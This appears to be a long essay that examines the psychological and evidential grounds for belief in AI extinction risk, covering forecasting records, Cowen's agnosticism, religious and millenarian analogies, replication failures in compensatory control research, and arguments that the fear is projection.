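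A separate project repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory with samples two and a half times as large. According to *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), 19 of them failed to replicate.

Defenders of the theory have answered the larger project. The commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* criticizes it for inattentive participants, participants working in a language that wasn't their own, poor translations and confusing instructions. It also reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment, both showing an effect of time. The criticism about attention has some basis, since 21.5% of the participants in the experiment on time failed a question about what they had just read. But when Calderon and colleagues left these people out, the effect stayed at 0.08. *Association between abstraction level and time* (Bausenhart,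 Ulrich and Kaup, 2023) gives the theory partial support. It found that people associate words about the future with abstract nouns. If distance in time were the cause, words about the past should show the same association, but they mostly didn't.

So there may be a link between time and abstraction, but it is probably much weaker than Hanson had reason to think in 2019. This doesn't settle whether people are overconfident about AI in 2060, because the experiment on time only compared tomorrow with next year, and Calderon and colleagues measured only how abstractly people thought. Hanson's argument also requires that abstract thinking makes people overconfident. The inconsistent survey answers are better evidence for him than the theory is, because they show directly that researchers' dates for advanced AI depend on how they are asked, whatever the psychological reason.

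### Why uncertainty is not safety

The best-known reply to Cowen is *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. ("MR" is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog.) Alexander accuses Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander himself thinks we will probably survive, putting the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, but he objects to Cowen's reasoning. He says he had trouble working out the strongest version of Cowen's case, so he answers three possible versions.

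One version of this view holds that hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either unless someone gives us a strong reason to think it will. This argument relies on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. A doctor who knows nothing about a new drug can reasonably doubt that it cures cancer, because most drugs don't. But if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, there would be no base rate to use, because no such ship has ever come, and it would be strange to conclude that we had nothing to worry about.

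One can look for cases that are roughly similar, but then the answer depends on which cases one picks. Alexander gives two examples:

- There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed everyone. This gives a base rate of about 0%.
- About a dozen times, a more intelligent human species has followed a less intelligent one, as *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and each time, he says, the new species wiped out the old. This gives a base rate of about 100%.

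Neither figure is reliable. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be around to count it, so any survivor would find a perfect record. Some human species lived alongside their successors for a very long time, and a species can disappear by gradually turning into another. Alexander doesn't need either figure to be right, because his point is that anyone who relies on one has to explain why AI resembles an invention more than a new species, or the other way round. That requires arguing about what AI is like, which Cowen advises us to stop doing.

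Another version of Cowen's argument is that the future could go in very many ways and extinction is only one of them, so it must be improbable. Alexander applies this reasoning to the starship. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, they might want to buy uranium, or they might all be long dead. By that reasoning, if he lists a hundred possibilities and the aliens kill us in only one, the risk would be 1%, and he could lower it by listing more.

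The trick is easiest to see when the possible outcomes stay the same and only the way of dividing them changes. Suppose someone gives every scenario on her list the same probability:

| How she divides the outcomes | Scenarios on the list | Scenarios in which we die | Apparent risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aliens kill us, or they don't | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| The aliens kill us, or they are harmless in one of 9 ways | 10 | 1 | 10% |
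| The aliens kill us, or they are harmless in one of 99 ways | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| The aliens kill us in one of 99 ways, or they are harmless | 100 | 99 | 99% |

The ship is the same in every row. To get from 10% to 1%, she only has to split "they are missionaries" into a separate scenario for each religion they might preach, and do the same with the scientists and the traders. A pessimist can reach 99% by listing poisons, diseases and weapons. The mistake is giving each new scenario the same probability as the old ones had. If there is a 60% chance that the aliens are harmless, dividing that outcome into 99 scenarios makes each one improbable, but they still add up to 60%.

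The same arithmetic applies to Cowen's claim that all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely. Among a hundred specific futures for AI, each with a probability of 1%, humanity might die out in 30, making the risk of extinction 30%, or in none, making it zero. An agnostic who won't say how many of these futures end in extinction has no grounds for calling the risk small.

In the remaining version of this view, people should treat a danger as unreal until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when, as he tells it, doctors found no study of whether the virus could spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it could, even though there was also none that it couldn't. He says that when nothing has been proved, people have to make a best guess and put a number on it. He complains that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility"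 could mean 1% or 33%, which lets Cowen tell people not to worry about the risk without seeming to dismiss it.

Alexander's rule for cases of complete ignorance is weaker than the rest of his reply. He says that someone asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up, should answer 50%, and that anyone who gives another figure must have more information. But 50% comes from counting two scenarios and giving them equal weight, which is the method he has just rejected. If bloxors might be greeblic, mauvish or tarnic, the same method gives a third. Complete ignorance doesn't justify any particular number, so it doesn't support Alexander's starting point any better than it supports a low one. His 33% has to be justified by the thinking he says he has done about AI, which he doesn't set out in this essay.

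He is also a little unfair to Cowen, who never writes that everything will be fine. Cowen expects great upheaval, wants people to keep trying to make AI safe, and has funded some of that work himself.

### What agnosticism supports

Cowen's argument that nobody can foresee the effects of superintelligence seriously weakens the case for Yudkowsky's more than 95% confidence in doom, especially when that confidence rests on a chain of claims about machines that nobody has built. It equally weakens the case for Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%, because someone who can't foresee the future can't be almost certain that a particular thing won't happen in it. The argument fits best with the views of the large group of researchers who answer 5% or 10% and wouldn't be very surprised to be wrong in either direction, and many of those researchers count as believers.

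Cowen doesn't stay agnostic himself. *Tyler Cowen*, a post on Stanford's Book Haven blog, quotes him as saying that he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world. An agnostic could say this, but would have to add that he had never been convinced of the opposite either. In an interview that he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argued that the worriers must make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. This puts the burden of proof on the worriers. There may be good political reasons to do so, such as that governments rarely give back powers they have taken, but these reasons don't follow from our ignorance of the future.

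In the essay he recommends that we "take the plunge". He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land, and answers that we can't stay on the ground. He argues that the calm period in which Americans grew up is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to preserve. We will face radical uncertainty whatever we do, and the only question is whether we get something in return. With AI we might get cheap and plentiful intelligence, help against other threats to our existence and a longer period of American leadership. If America waits, he expects China to build the technology instead. He thinks no international agreement could prevent this, because countries can't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

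This argument is a serious answer to people who want everything to stay as it is, but most people who find extinction scenarios compelling want something else. AI could be developed more slowly, and some ways of building it may be safer than others. Someone who accepts that AI will be built can still ask for safety checks. Even if one kind of uncertainty is unavoidable, that is a poor reason to add another.

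The recommendation also depends on Cowen's predictions that the good from radical technological change will considerably outweigh the bad, that AI will probably upset most people's settled arrangements, and that countries won't cooperate. These predictions are about the medium term, which he says no one is good at predicting. He supports the first with the example of the printing press, which he says anyone redoing history would accept "in a heartbeat". But we judge the printing press as descendants of the people who survived its effects, so our judgement is weak evidence about a technology that might leave no descendants. Cowen may well be right on all three points, but he can't defend them without the sort of argument about the future that he regards as an illusion when believers make it.

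### The record of AI forecasts

Past predictions are a partial test of whether anyone can foresee the future of AI. People have been making them since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed.

Early forecasts predicted much faster progress than actually occurred. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Hanson told AI Impacts that researchers in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess would have to be smart enough for anything, because they didn't appreciate how many different tasks there are. He counts earlier waves of excitement in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1990s, each started by an impressive demonstration. Specialists still make this kind of mistake.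 In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they do. Ten years later hospitals still need radiologists, partly because reading scans is only part of the job.

More recent forecasts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance by 2025 and the specialists 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI models, and the superforecasters were further off, despite their better general record.

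Hanson based his own forecast largely on the past. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and he saw nothing in the current boom that distinguished it from earlier ones. He reasoned that innovation usually consists of many small improvements and only a few large ones, which makes human-level AI much less likely to arrive soon. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If a single breakthrough could produce human-level AI at any moment, the chance of its arriving next year is about 1 in 200, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to justify doing something now. But if it takes thousands of small steps at a steady pace, the wait might be 10% longer or shorter than 200 years, and the chance for next year is practically zero.

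Hanson's forecast covers the next century, so seven years can't prove it wrong, but part of his reasoning looks weaker by late 2026. He thought that intelligence consists mostly of many separate tools, each good for a limited range of tasks. Since then, companies have built single models that write software, translate, pass professional exams and solve olympiad problems. He could reply that such a model contains thousands of small tools, or that the tasks it can't yet do are the hard ones. Still, the experienced researchers he relied on to judge how far AI had left to go were, as a group, surprised by the speed of progress.

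Alexander argues against Cowen by pointing out that people once said nobody could know when advanced AI would arrive, and then behaved as though it must be far off. When you have no idea when something will happen, he writes, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'". The blog post *response to tyler cowen on ai risk* claims that Cowen also thought recent progress in AI was unpredictable, but that some people predicted it, and that these same people, including the heads of the leading companies, now worry about controlling AI.

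Some people who foresaw rapid AI progress expect it to go well, which weakens the case for trusting warnings of extinction from others who foresaw it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known optimists about AI, predicted in 1999 that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, long before most researchers took such a date seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants who had made better short-term predictions didn't have noticeably higher or lower estimates of the risk of extinction.

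Predicting what AI will be able to do is only part of predicting whether it will kill us. A forecaster can extend a curve of test scores by a few years and be roughly right, but she can't use the curve to predict what goals a superintelligence would have, whether people could correct it or how governments would react. She also can't learn from a record of past results. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about 30% of those days. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because it can happen only once and would leave no survivors.

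Humanity's continued survival is only weak evidence against a high risk of extinction. A believer might put the risk at 33% over the next 75 years, spread evenly, and a sceptic might put it at 1%. The believer then gives humanity about a 99.5% chance of surviving any single year, and the sceptic gives it about 99.99%. Each safe year shifts the odds in the sceptic's favour by a factor of only about 1.005. Doubling the odds would take more than a century of safe years, which is longer than the period either forecast covers.

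Anyone who expects AI to cause extinction soon has made a prediction that time can test. If a believer is 90% sure that AI will kill everyone within five years and it doesn't, the odds that the sceptic is right rise about tenfold. Cowen's doubts about foresight therefore apply least to the boldest believers and most to the moderate ones, who may never see evidence that could correct their estimates.

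## The view that expecting the end meets a need for control and meaning

People have been wrongly predicting the end of the world for about two thousand years. Wikipedia's list of predicted dates has more than 200 entries, most from the Jewish, Christian and Muslim traditions, according to Thelot (2026) in *The AI Apocalypse*. This record suggests that people can expect the end for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Expecting it might make a confusing world seem orderly, or give someone who feels useless something important to do. If belief in AI extinction meets the same needs, it could spread even without good evidence.

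### The comparison with religious prophecy

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued that the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had rewritten the ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses without God. The Jews and Christians who wrote those texts felt at odds with the world and hoped for a new one, where they would have bodies that didn't decay. Moravec and Kurzweil hope for much the same from machines, because they think people will one day move their minds into them. The science journalist Adam Becker extends the criticism to much of Silicon Valley in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He treats the hope of living forever in space and the fear of superintelligence as parts of one ideology, in which technology determines humanity's fate.

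Thelot makes the most detailed comparison, describing six stages that most millenarian beliefs share. Millenarians expect a catastrophe to destroy the present world and a perfect world to replace it. The last column of the table lists who in the AI debate tends to hold each idea.

| Stage | Christian version | AI version, according to Thelot | Who tends to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed world | Sin and suffering | Weak bodies and limited minds | Optimists such as Kurzweil |
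| Prophecy | A warning of the end | AI will free us from our bodies | Optimists such as Kurzweil |
| Tribulation | Disasters and mass deception | Lost jobs and social upheaval | People on all sides |
| Humanity at stake | The battle with the Antichrist | A superintelligence with the wrong goals | Believers in the extinction risk |
| Rescue | Christ returns | Researchers learn to control AI's goals | Believers who think this is possible |
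| Paradise | The Kingdom of God | Abundance and digital immortality | Optimists, and believers who expect a rescue |

Few people hold all six ideas, but Yudkowsky comes close. He expects a superintelligence to exterminate us by default, but to create a permanent utopia if researchers get its goals exactly right. His institute used to be called the Singularity Institute. The singularity is the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, and many optimists look forward to it.

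The comparison also fits some habits of the community around LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Valentine is an insider who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that ran workshops on clear thinking, in 2012. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he complains that members call outsiders "normies" or "NPCs", video game characters that no player controls. He also hears people ask whether it is ethical to have children who may never grow up, and say that saving for retirement is pointless. People who talk this way resemble a religious elect, a small group who understand what is coming and arrange their lives around it.

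In 2010 a LessWrong user known as Roko described a kind of hell. He suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to build it. Some readers were badly frightened, and Yudkowsky banned the subject. Others noticed the likeness to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so large. But the argument that AI will kill us doesn't depend on Roko's idea.

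The comparison also fails in other ways. The most obviously comforting part of Christian prophecy is that the faithful enter the Kingdom of God, and an extinction scenario has no equivalent, since a superintelligence that killed everyone would also kill the people who saw it coming. Thelot writes that in both stories the catastrophe is inevitable and must happen before paradise can arrive, but most people who believe AI could cause extinction want to prevent it. Many also think it probably won't happen. A researcher may devote her career to a danger she considers 10% likely, but it would be unusual for a Christian to give the Second Coming only a 10% chance.

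Thelot's stages also fit dangers that have nothing to do with faith. One of Thelot's examples of a rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, they would warn the public, many people would panic, engineers would try to deflect it, and everyone would be happier afterwards. So we learn little about why people believe a warning by finding this pattern in it. Thelot still concludes that the parallels with religion make AI warnings less important for policy, but that follows only if such parallels count against a prediction.

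Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, thinks earlier fears of technology are a better comparison for AI fears than Christianity is. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), he points out that Christian millenarians expected Christ to bring a utopia, while people now expect machines to bring destruction. He still finds the psychological effects on believers "remarkably similar". He dates the first popular fear of this kind to the end of the First World War, when people across the West began to worry that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming.

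Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow a similar pattern. Intellectuals describe something that could destroy civilisation in principle, then some of them, followed by activists and journalists, vividly portray it as about to happen. The public loses interest after 20 or 30 years, usually though no one has refuted the original argument. He traces the demand for such stories to the First World War, which shattered many people's faith in steady progress and left them feeling that humanity would inevitably destroy itself with its own inventions.

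Only survivors could have written this list, and the same is true of Alexander's count of harmless inventions. Some of the dangers on it also shrank because people took them seriously. Landau-Taylor himself says that air scrubbers and better waste treatment, which most wealthy countries made compulsory in the 1970s, largely solved pollution. He also thinks the fear of a climate apocalypse is baseless, and readers who disagree will find his list less reassuring. He accepts that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits.

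His history also makes it harder to explain these fears by a universal human need. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before 1918, even though trains, factories and electric light had been changing daily life since the 1860s. People in 1880 presumably wanted control and meaning as much as we do. If he is right, that need can't produce such a fear by itself, and something else, such as a terrible war, has to make an apocalypse believable.

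### How a frightening belief could comfort

Suppose a young man can barely afford his rent, thinks he may lose his job, and reads every day about wars and floods. These troubles have different causes, and he can't do much about any of them. Then he becomes convinced that superintelligence will decide humanity's fate within ten years. This danger is worse than all the others combined, but it is a single danger, and it makes the others matter less, so he can stop worrying about his pension. Although he is more frightened than before, his life feels simpler and more important, and he knows what to do, because he can retrain as a safety researcher, give money or write to politicians.

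The young man gains a sense of order from having one explanation for everything, as could anyone who shares his belief. He also gains a sense of purpose from having a task, but only people who act on the belief get this. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is "somewhat likely" to destroy humanity and then carries on as usual probably gets little of either. So this explanation suits committed believers much better than the majorities in opinion polls. Even committed believers may get only part of the comfort that religion offers. The psychologist Matthew Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people can tolerate distressing threats if they expect both a personal role in the end and a utopia afterwards.

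Compensatory control theory holds that people find randomness unpleasant and want to feel that they control what happens to them. When they can't, they look for control or order elsewhere, including in their beliefs. A sick man's mother may come to believe more firmly that God has a plan, and a citizen in a chaotic economy may want a stronger government. Blaming misfortune on an enemy can serve the same purpose, because people can watch an enemy and perhaps defeat him, whereas they can't defeat bad luck.

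### The experiments on lost control

Aaron Kay and colleagues reported the best-known evidence for the theory in *God and the Government* (2008). In their first experiment, they asked some participants to describe a recent good event that they had controlled completely, and others to describe one that they had not controlled at all. They asked only for good events so that unhappy memories wouldn't explain any difference between the groups. Participants then rated how likely God, or some other nonhuman being, was to be at least partly in control of events in the universe. Those who had recalled a lack of control gave higher ratings. The type of event recalled made no difference to the ratings when the questions described God as a creator instead of a controller, which suggested that people were looking for control and not just for any comforting idea.

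Kay and colleagues found a similar pattern for governments. Across 67 countries, people who felt less control over their own lives tended to want the government to take more responsibility. In an experiment, participants whose sense of control had been threatened defended their political system more strongly.

Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky (2008) tested whether a lack of control makes people see patterns that aren't there. In *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, they showed participants grainy pictures, some containing a faint object and others only random dots. Participants made to feel that they lacked control saw more objects in the random dots. In other experiments, such participants were quicker to suspect a conspiracy behind ambiguous events. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes a related finding in which people who had thought about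 lacking control preferred theories of development in stages to theories of continuous development.

The research on enemies is the most relevant to extinction scenarios. In *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010), Daniel Sullivan, Mark Landau and Zachary Rothschild reported four studies. In one, participants who had been reminded how little control they had over everyday dangers believed more strongly that a political enemy, the candidate they opposed in the 2008 American presidential election, was conspiring against them. In another, participants whose control had been threatened felt more in control and saw less risk in the world after thinking about an enemy whose power was unclear. If this result is sound, believing in a powerful enemy can make people feel safer.

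Being able to foresee a disaster might also be reassuring. *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* reports that people who lost control believed more strongly that some people can see the future, and that believing this made people feel more in control. None of these experiments was about AI, but an extinction scenario has many of the features that supposedly attract people who feel powerless. It proceeds in stages, makes sense of confusing news, predicts the future, and has a powerful enemy.

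### What happened when researchers repeated them

The first experiment by Kay and colleagues had only nine people in each group. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) repeated the part about a controlling God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. The team included Kay and published its plan before collecting any data. Participants rated their belief on a scale from 1 to 7.

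| Country | Participants | Average belief after recalling control | Average belief after recalling no control | How strongly the data favour no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 438 | 2.76 | 2.55 | 5.4 to 1 |
| United States | 391 | 3.20 | 3.37 | 11.2 to 1 |

The last column compares how well two hypotheses predicted the results. In the American sample, for example, the results were about 11 times more probable if the memory task had no effect than if it strengthened belief in a controlling God. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists this one attempt to repeat the study and marks it as failed.

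The earlier evidence was more favourable, though weak. Hoogeveen and colleagues found seven studies that had made the same comparison as part of a larger design. Together with the original, these supported the effect, but the results varied widely and most samples were small. Hoogeveen and colleagues also calculate that if the effect were as large as wider research on lost control suggests, an experiment the size of the original would have had at most a 17% chance of detecting it.

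The wider research also has problems. In 2015 Landau, Kay and Whitson combined 55 studies of how people respond to a loss of control. They found a modest average correlation of 0.24 and no sign that researchers had left negative results unpublished. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder (2018) reported that a probable coding error had hidden this publication bias, and their corrected average was 0.19. They also ran seven experiments on conspiracy beliefs, belief in the paranormal and illusory patterns, and none supported the theory.

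The results for conspiracy beliefs are the most relevant here, because an extinction scenario, like a conspiracy theory, involves a hidden agent with a plan. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* proposes that lost control might attract people only to conspiracies with somebody clearly in charge, such as a Soviet plot to weaken America by starting the hippie movement. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues, 2024) lists that paper among the failed attempts to show that recalling a lack of control strengthens conspiracy beliefs. It also cites a meta-analysis by Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt (2020), which found that threatening people's control had only a small and statistically non-significant effect on such beliefs.

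These failures may show that the theory is wrong, or only that the experiments didn't make anyone feel powerless. In the study by Hoogeveen and colleagues, participants asked to describe an uncontrollable event did report having had much less control over it, but they felt just as much in control of their lives in general as the other group did. The events they described help explain why. One American had gone out to dinner with his wife and a neighbour, and the neighbour had quietly paid the bill. He had no control over that, but it is unlikely to make someone want to believe in a god who controls the universe.

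Whitson and Galinsky let participants choose any kind of event to recall, which creates a different problem. Bukowski and colleagues analysed more than a thousand memories from earlier experiments and found that memories of having control differed from memories of lacking it in several other ways, including how emotional they were. If recalling such events does change people's beliefs, the cause may be their mood rather than a loss of control.

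Hoogeveen and colleagues did find one result that fits the theory. Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God (a correlation of −0.14). The Dutch showed no such pattern, perhaps because people in a secular country with a strong welfare state rely less on God. But the American result doesn't show that feeling powerless causes belief. Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that the belief could instead cause the feeling, since someone who thinks God controls events has good reason to think she doesn't control them herself.

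The theory may still be right about people who have felt insecure for years, because asking someone to recall a memory can't reproduce that experience. But so far there is little good evidence that making people feel powerless causes them to believe in a god or a conspiracy, and these experiments didn't test whether it makes them believe in AI extinction scenarios.

### Fear of AI as a habit

Valentine instead offers evidence from his own life. He had been trying to save the world for about a decade when he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality. He left in 2018, and says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

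In 2022 Valentine described how he thinks the habit of dwelling on the end of the world works. A person has some inner pain, unrelated to AI, that they can't bear to feel, and thinking hard about the end of the world distracts them from it. These thoughts also put their body on alert, as if an attacker were in the room, and the alarm makes the danger seem more real. They then think about it more, and the pain remains. At his worst, Valentine became severely depressed and came close to suicide, but he also remembers how exciting it was when even small decisions seemed to affect whether humanity survived. He recommends noticing the fear as a physical sensation, a little at a time, before trying to solve anything.

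Valentine doesn't deny that AI is dangerous and grants that the arguments may be correct. But he thinks frightened people are in no state to judge them, and that what they do about the danger tends to make it worse. By his test, if your heart is pounding but nothing you do in the next few minutes will affect whether you live, your body has misread the situation.

His account divided the community, and some members recognised themselves in it. One said the advice would once have helped him a great deal, though he still thought AI might kill everyone. Others answered that their inner lives were nothing like this and that they expected AI to wipe out humanity anyway. Several objected that Valentine could say the same about anything people care about, even a baseball team, and that he had protected himself from criticism by treating disagreement as a symptom of the addiction. Another reader questioned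 the test by imagining a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless he finds the five-digit code to his door. Trying every code at one per second takes nearly 28 hours, so his life doesn't depend on the next few minutes, but he still has good reason to hurry. Someone replied that panic wouldn't help the prisoner, who mostly needs patience.

These replies suggest that Valentine has explained some people's distress but not their belief. If he were right about the source of the belief, people who calmed down should tend to stop believing, but at least one reader who accepted his diagnosis kept believing. People who had never felt the panic should also be less likely to believe, yet several said they did. The replies can't show how common either kind of person is, because people choose whether to comment.

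Valentine is more tentative in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He recalls that his parents had lived through so many predictions of doom that they shrugged at each new one. His father thought people who couldn't face their own deaths were projecting their fear of death onto the world. Valentine suspects that very early childhood trauma may play a similar part for some believers, but says he isn't sure this is happening at all. He admits this kind of explanation is hard to disprove, and that people who are confident in their view of AI could reasonably ignore it.

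Valentine therefore wants the community to ask whether its fear has an emotional source if, by January 2028, doom still seems about as imminent as it did when he wrote. The first person to reply to the essay objects that most people with short timelines consider the years from 2032 to 2037 the most likely, and don't expect anything terrible to happen by 2028. A few years without catastrophe would also be weak evidence for Valentine's explanation, since people can be wrong about a date for reasons other than an unhappy childhood.

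### Believers who feel helpless

The main objection to the idea that people believe in AI extinction for comfort is that many believers are miserable. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* advises people living under the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting everything they value to be destroyed within a decade or two. Some of the people Valentine describes feel that humanity is almost certainly doomed and that all they can do is die with dignity. Having a single explanation for the future doesn't seem to have given them any control.

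Valentine could answer that drinking makes alcoholics miserable too, and they still drink to avoid something that feels worse. This is possible, but it makes the explanation very hard to test, because anyone defending it can call believers comforted if they feel better and addicted if they feel worse. To support the explanation, someone would have to show that believers were unusually distressed before they started worrying about AI.

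People who want to feel that someone is in control also have easier options, such as trusting the government to regulate AI or trusting the companies to know what they are doing. Compensatory control theory began as an account of why people turn to powerful protectors, so it seems to predict that people who feel powerless will find these options attractive. It doesn't explain why they would choose to believe in an enemy that nobody can stop. The enemies in the study by Sullivan and colleagues were ordinary human opponents, whom people could at least hope to beat.

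This objection is weaker against the idea that believers gain a sense of purpose, because a task can give life meaning without making anyone happy. A nurse in a wartime hospital may be exhausted and frightened and still feel that her work matters. In *sam's shortform*, sam describes growing more and more anxious about AI extinction over about a year, starting in March 2023. Now sam feels anxious when taking action against the risk and depressed when not, but the anxiety is about things like preparing presentations and no longer about the end of the world. Having something to do seems to have reduced sam's terror to ordinary nervousness.

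But Sam was frightened first and found relief in the work later. If the same is true of most believers, having a task helps them live with the belief but can't be why they came to hold it.

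## The view that the fear is projection, prejudice or self-interest

Some critics trace the fear of AI to the character and circumstances of the people who express it. They say that ambitious people project their own ambition onto AI, that humans distrust a mind unlike their own, or that warnings of extinction bring money and influence to the people who give them. Critics often make these charges together, even though the first two imply that the person is afraid, and someone who only wants to sell a product needn't be.

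### Projection

Psychologists use "projection" to mean attributing to others what we would rather not see in ourselves. A man tempted to cheat at cards, for example, may suspect everyone else at the table of cheating.

*Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) is a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski about why the idea of superintelligence persuades so many clever people. He begins by recalling that when he lived in Vermont, he used to drive home through the forest at night listening to a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. He sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. AI scenarios give him the same feeling. He concludes that he is easy to persuade, so the fact that an argument convinces him proves little.

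Cegłowski thinks very clever people are more easily persuaded by AI extinction scenarios, because they can follow a long chain of abstract reasoning to a preposterous conclusion and still trust it. When he gave the talk, no experiment could have tested that conclusion. He says enthusiasts also respect outlandish ideas, which they see as a sign of the courage to follow an argument to the end. He thinks the belief also flatters programmers by making them the few heroes who can save the universe.

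Cegłowski therefore recommends judging the believers as well as their arguments. Suppose people in robes come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years, and after an hour you can't find a flaw in their case. He thinks you would still be right to send them away, because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He calls this the outside view. He also gives about a dozen objections to the argument itself before he turns to the people who accept it.

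However, he opens the talk with a story that shows the limits of the outside view. In 1945, the physicists at Los Alamos asked whether testing an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. They too lived in a remote compound and worried about something that sounded absurd, but they settled the question by calculating, which nobody could have done by looking at how they lived. Cegłowski points out that they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody has comparable laws for minds. The lack of such laws makes the inside view of AI less reliable without making the outside view any better.

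Cegłowski's version of projection is "AI cosplay". Bostrom lists six skills that a machine would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and to Cegłowski, believers in Silicon Valley seem to be trying to acquire these skills themselves. His favourite example is Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had teams working on reinventing cities. Cegłowski compares such people to nine-year-olds camping in the garden who mistake their own shadows on the tent for a monster. But in much of what he describes, the belief comes first. If people become ruthless because they have imagined a ruthless machine, their ruthlessness can't explain why they imagined it. Cegłowski describes a feedback loop, so he probably thinks the influence runs both ways, but the resemblance between believers and the machine they imagine doesn't show which came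 first.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, thinks technologists picture superintelligence as a ruthless monopolist because that is what they know, and so have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image". He starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries, which keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never consider whether it was a good idea. Then he realised that we already live among machines with no such insight, namely corporations. A start-up also pursues a single goal, grows as fast as it can and tries to destroy its competitors. He thinks superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as reasonably picture a kind genie, or a mathematician who proves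 theorems no human can understand.

Chiang rejects the idea that the warnings are a ploy to distract people from what technology companies do with their data, because Mark Zuckerberg would then have been giving the loudest warnings, and he was fairly relaxed about AI. This is a good argument, but it also counts against Chiang's own theory. If executives feared AI because they saw their own companies in it, Zuckerberg should have been one of the most frightened, since Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things".

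Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). As a psychiatrist, he is reluctant to diagnose projection in anyone he doesn't know very well. He describes patients who say their husband hates their children. An amateur therapist suggests that the patient is the one who hates them, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. Alexander also thinks that anyone who looks for resemblances will find them. He argues that by Chiang's method we could conclude that black holes are only physicists' image of themselves, because Einstein was a superstar whose fame drew money away from the humanities.

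Alexander adds that the worry didn't start in Silicon Valley. Bostrom was at Oxford and, Alexander thinks, Yudkowsky was in Chicago when they developed the theory. Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. If Alexander is right, projection can explain at most why executives found someone else's argument appealing.

The resemblance between companies and dangerous AIs may also be real. Alexander writes that everyone who works at Facebook knows people value meaningful offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If Chiang is right about corporations, people have already built something that pursues its goal at their expense, and a technologist who has seen this happen has a reason to worry about AI. Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to introduce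 the subject. That is largely true, but Chiang also wrote that the fears don't have to reflect a real threat, and the comparison with companies doesn't support that claim.

In *Intelligence* (2017), the philosopher Stephen Cave suggests that we dread clever robots because people have long used claims of superior intelligence to justify dominating others. He traces the idea that clever people should rule to Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings, and to Aristotle, who thought that people with less reason were slaves by nature. European colonisers later used the same idea to justify taking land and killing the people who lived there. In the twentieth century, according to Cave, California alone forcibly sterilised 20,000 women after they did badly in intelligence tests.

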